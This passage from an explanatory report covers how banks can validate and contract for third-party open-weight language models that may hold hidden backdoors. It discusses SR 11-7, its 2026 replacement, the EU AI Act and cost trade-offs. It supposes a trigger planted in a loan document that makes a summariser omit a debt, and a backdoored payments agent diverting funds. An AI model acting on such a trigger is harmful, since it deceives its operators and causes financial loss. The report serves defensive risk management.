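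Constantin reports that DoorDash estimated it could take up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, while most of its other uses could switch almost at once. The bank can shorten the work by practising the switch and by keeping its fine-tuning data and tests, which it can reuse with another base model. The substitute should come from a different lineage, because a model from the same family might have the same backdoor. For loan summaries, staff can also read the documents themselves.

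Limited permissions, monitoring and a replacement model kept ready can reduce the damage from a backdoor that every earlier check missed, so the bank should not spend most of its effort before adopting a model.

### SR 11-7 and its replacement

American banks had procedures like these long before they used language models. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued with another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default, and model risk as the possibility of harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and have each one reviewed by people with enough independence, knowledge and authority to get it changed, a principle it called "effective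 challenge".

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Reviewers assessed the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design made sense and what evidence supported it. They monitored the model in use, partly by comparing it with alternatives. They also did outcomes analysis, comparing the model's predictions with what later happened. The same principles applied to models a bank bought from a supplier.

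On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance emphasises matching model risk management to a bank's size and the risk of its models. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) describes the guidance as explicitly non-enforceable. The agencies also withdrew related documents, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (Orrick, 2026).

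The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because, as the OCC explains in a statement quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore applies to a conventional classifier that flags suspicious payments but not to a model that writes loan summaries. It is less clear how a bank should treat a generative base model it has fine-tuned to output only a risk score. Leung reports that the agencies plan a separate request for information on AI model risk, so specific guidance may take some time.

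Banks still have a general duty to operate safely. Separate guidance from 2023 covers their business arrangements with third parties, "by contract or otherwise", though it is unclear whether downloading free weights creates such an arrangement. A bank can also apply SR 11-7's method to a generative model. That would be sensible, because the method is well tested and bank staff already know it, but parts of it work poorly when the developer keeps its training data and training methods private.

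### Validation without the training records

A reviewer of a bank's credit model can ask which borrowers the data covered, why the developers chose each variable, and which alternatives they rejected. With a third-party base model, the bank can answer these questions only about its own fine-tuning. If the developer pretrained the model on 18 trillion tokens and the bank fine-tuned it on 100 million, the bank has full records for about 0.0006% of the training text.

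When a supplier kept its model's methods secret, SR 11-7 let a bank rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when the inputs change. Sensitivity analysis suits a credit formula, because two applicants with nearly the same finances should get nearly the same score. It is a poor way to look for a backdoor, because the reviewer is unlikely to try the input that triggers it.

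Comparing the model's output with another model's is more promising. A backdoor in one model is unlikely to affect a model from an unrelated developer in the same way, so the bank can have both summarise the same loan file, and an employee can read the original if the summaries differ. But the bank has to pay to run both models, and many disagreements will be harmless differences in wording.

Outcomes analysis is also difficult, because no later event shows whether a summary was accurate in the way that a default shows whether a credit model was right about a borrower. Experts have to grade the summaries, and they may disagree. Secrecy about training data also makes public benchmark scores less reliable, because the bank can't check whether the model saw the answers during pretraining. The bank can avoid that problem by testing with private documents written after the model's release.

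A supplier's secrecy interferes least with monitoring. When a bank runs a model on its own servers, the weights stay the same until the bank changes them, so if errors suddenly rise, the bank can look for a change in the inputs or the surrounding software. With a hosted model, it also has to consider whether the supplier changed the model.

### NIST's framework and the EU AI Act

NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for organisations of every kind. The framework is voluntary for companies that modify base models, unless a contract or another rule requires them to follow it. It recommends that companies document the legal and technical risks of third-party software and data, plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. It has no pass mark and no test for backdoors. For the bank,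 it is mainly useful as a checklist that auditors and business partners will recognise.

The EU AI Act is binding, but ordinary fine-tuning stays far below the one-third computing threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. Developers commonly estimate training computing as

6 × *N* × *D* operations,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Full fine-tuning leaves *N* unchanged, so only the number of tokens matters for a rough comparison. If the original training used 18 trillion tokens, the bank would need to fine-tune on about 6 trillion to reach the threshold. It has 100 million.

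If a company doesn't know how much compute the original training used and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for most models. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of that. A company that does as much further training as Anysphere did on Kimi K2.5 could come much closer to the threshold, so it should calculate its own total.

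A company that crosses the threshold becomes the legal provider of the modified model, but its duties cover only the modification. It generally has to document its changes, give information to companies that build on the modified model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. It doesn't have to reconstruct the original developer's data, so full compliance wouldn't make the pretraining easier to validate.

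A company far below the threshold can still take on duties. Some licences exclude the EU, including those for some of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Under the guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for EU customers can become the model's provider even if it hasn't modified the model. Duties can also depend on the intended use. The Act classes most systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, and a company that turns a general-purpose model into one will have duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight once those rules apply. A system that summarises business loans would probably not be classed as high-risk.

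### What a contract adds

Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, IANS reports. A free licence gives a company permission to use the weights but little else. The common MIT licence provides the files without any warranty and excludes the developer's liability. A negotiated contract can add promises from the developer, though each has limits.

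| Issue | Free weights | What a contract can add | Limit of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Usually none | A promise that the supplier knows of no hidden behaviour | The customer has to find the behaviour and may have to prove that the supplier knew |
| Notice of incidents | No duty to tell users | Notice within a fixed number of days | The supplier has to discover the incident first |
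| Audit rights | Freedom to examine the weights, but no right to see training records | Access to training records, test results or an outside auditor's report | A reseller may not have the original developer's records |
| Compensation | Usually none | Payment for specified losses | The contract may cap it far below the actual loss |
| Continued use | The customer keeps its copy | Notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the model | The right to use the model may end with the contract |

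A supplier's warranty against hidden behaviour offers limited protection if the contract caps compensation at one year's fees. If a bank pays $500,000 a year and a backdoor causes a $20 million loss, the bank would have to cover at least $19.5 million itself. The warranty also may not cover a backdoor planted by an insider or intruder if it applies only to hidden behaviour that the supplier's managers knew about.

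The most useful contract term for managing backdoors is probably one that requires the supplier to notify customers of incidents. A supplier investigating a break-in at its offices may learn that a model was altered long before any customer could detect the change. People who downloaded the same model for free may never be told, especially if the developer stops publishing its list of vulnerabilities, as Z.ai did.

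Buyers should also check which company is making the promise. A company that sells a fine-tuned version of Qwen can vouch for its own training, but it may know no more about Alibaba's than the buyer does. The contract should at least require the seller to name the base model and announce any change to it. Under that term, Cursor would have had to tell its customers about Kimi K2.5. This also matters for hosted models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs Qwen on a US service provider's infrastructure. Such hosting contracts typically cover the servers and data handling, and leave the customer responsible for the weights it chose.

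### A bank's choice for summaries and for payments

Suppose that the bank has narrowed its choice to two base models. One is free and writes better summaries. The other comes with a contract, and would cost the bank $100,000 a year more once it counts the fees and the time staff spend correcting mistakes. The bank suspects that the free model is more likely to contain a harmful backdoor. Let *p* be the extra chance each year that such a backdoor causes a loss, and let *L* be the size of the loss. If the bank considers only average cost, the free model is the better choice when

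*p* < $100,000 / *L*.

For loan summaries, the main danger is that a dishonest borrower who knows the trigger will put it in a document so that the summary leaves out a large debt. Loan officers still check the main figures against the originals, so the bank estimates that it would lose $2 million before anyone noticed. The free model is then the better choice if *p* is below 5%. The bank doesn't need an exact value for *p*. Since there is no confirmed case of a reputable developer planting a backdoor, it can reasonably judge that the extra risk is below 5% a year and choose the free model.

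The bank also wants an agent that pays suppliers and moves money between accounts. If a backdoor could send out $200 million before staff stopped it, the free model is the better choice only if *p* is below 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. No current scan or argument about the developer's motives can show that the risk is that small. The bank may also care about more than average cost, since a single loss that large could threaten its survival. It therefore has good reason to reject the free model for this job, even though it accepted it for summaries.

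But choosing the other model doesn't make the agent safe, because that model might have a backdoor too, and the contract won't cover a $200 million loss. The bank gains more by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose a separate program limits the agent's total payments to $50,000 a day and sends anything above that to an employee for approval. If staff reconcile the accounts at least every five days, the most the agent could lose without approval is $250,000. The free model would then be the better choice at any *p* below 40%. The agent would be less useful for large payments, but the bank's safety would no longer depend much on which base model it chose.

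These calculations hold only if the two systems stay separate. If the agent takes payment details from loan summaries, a borrower who can corrupt a summary may be able to redirect a payment, and the summariser becomes as dangerous as the agent. The agent should instead take account numbers from the bank's own verified records. Using base models from different lineages would also make it less likely that one backdoor affects both systems.
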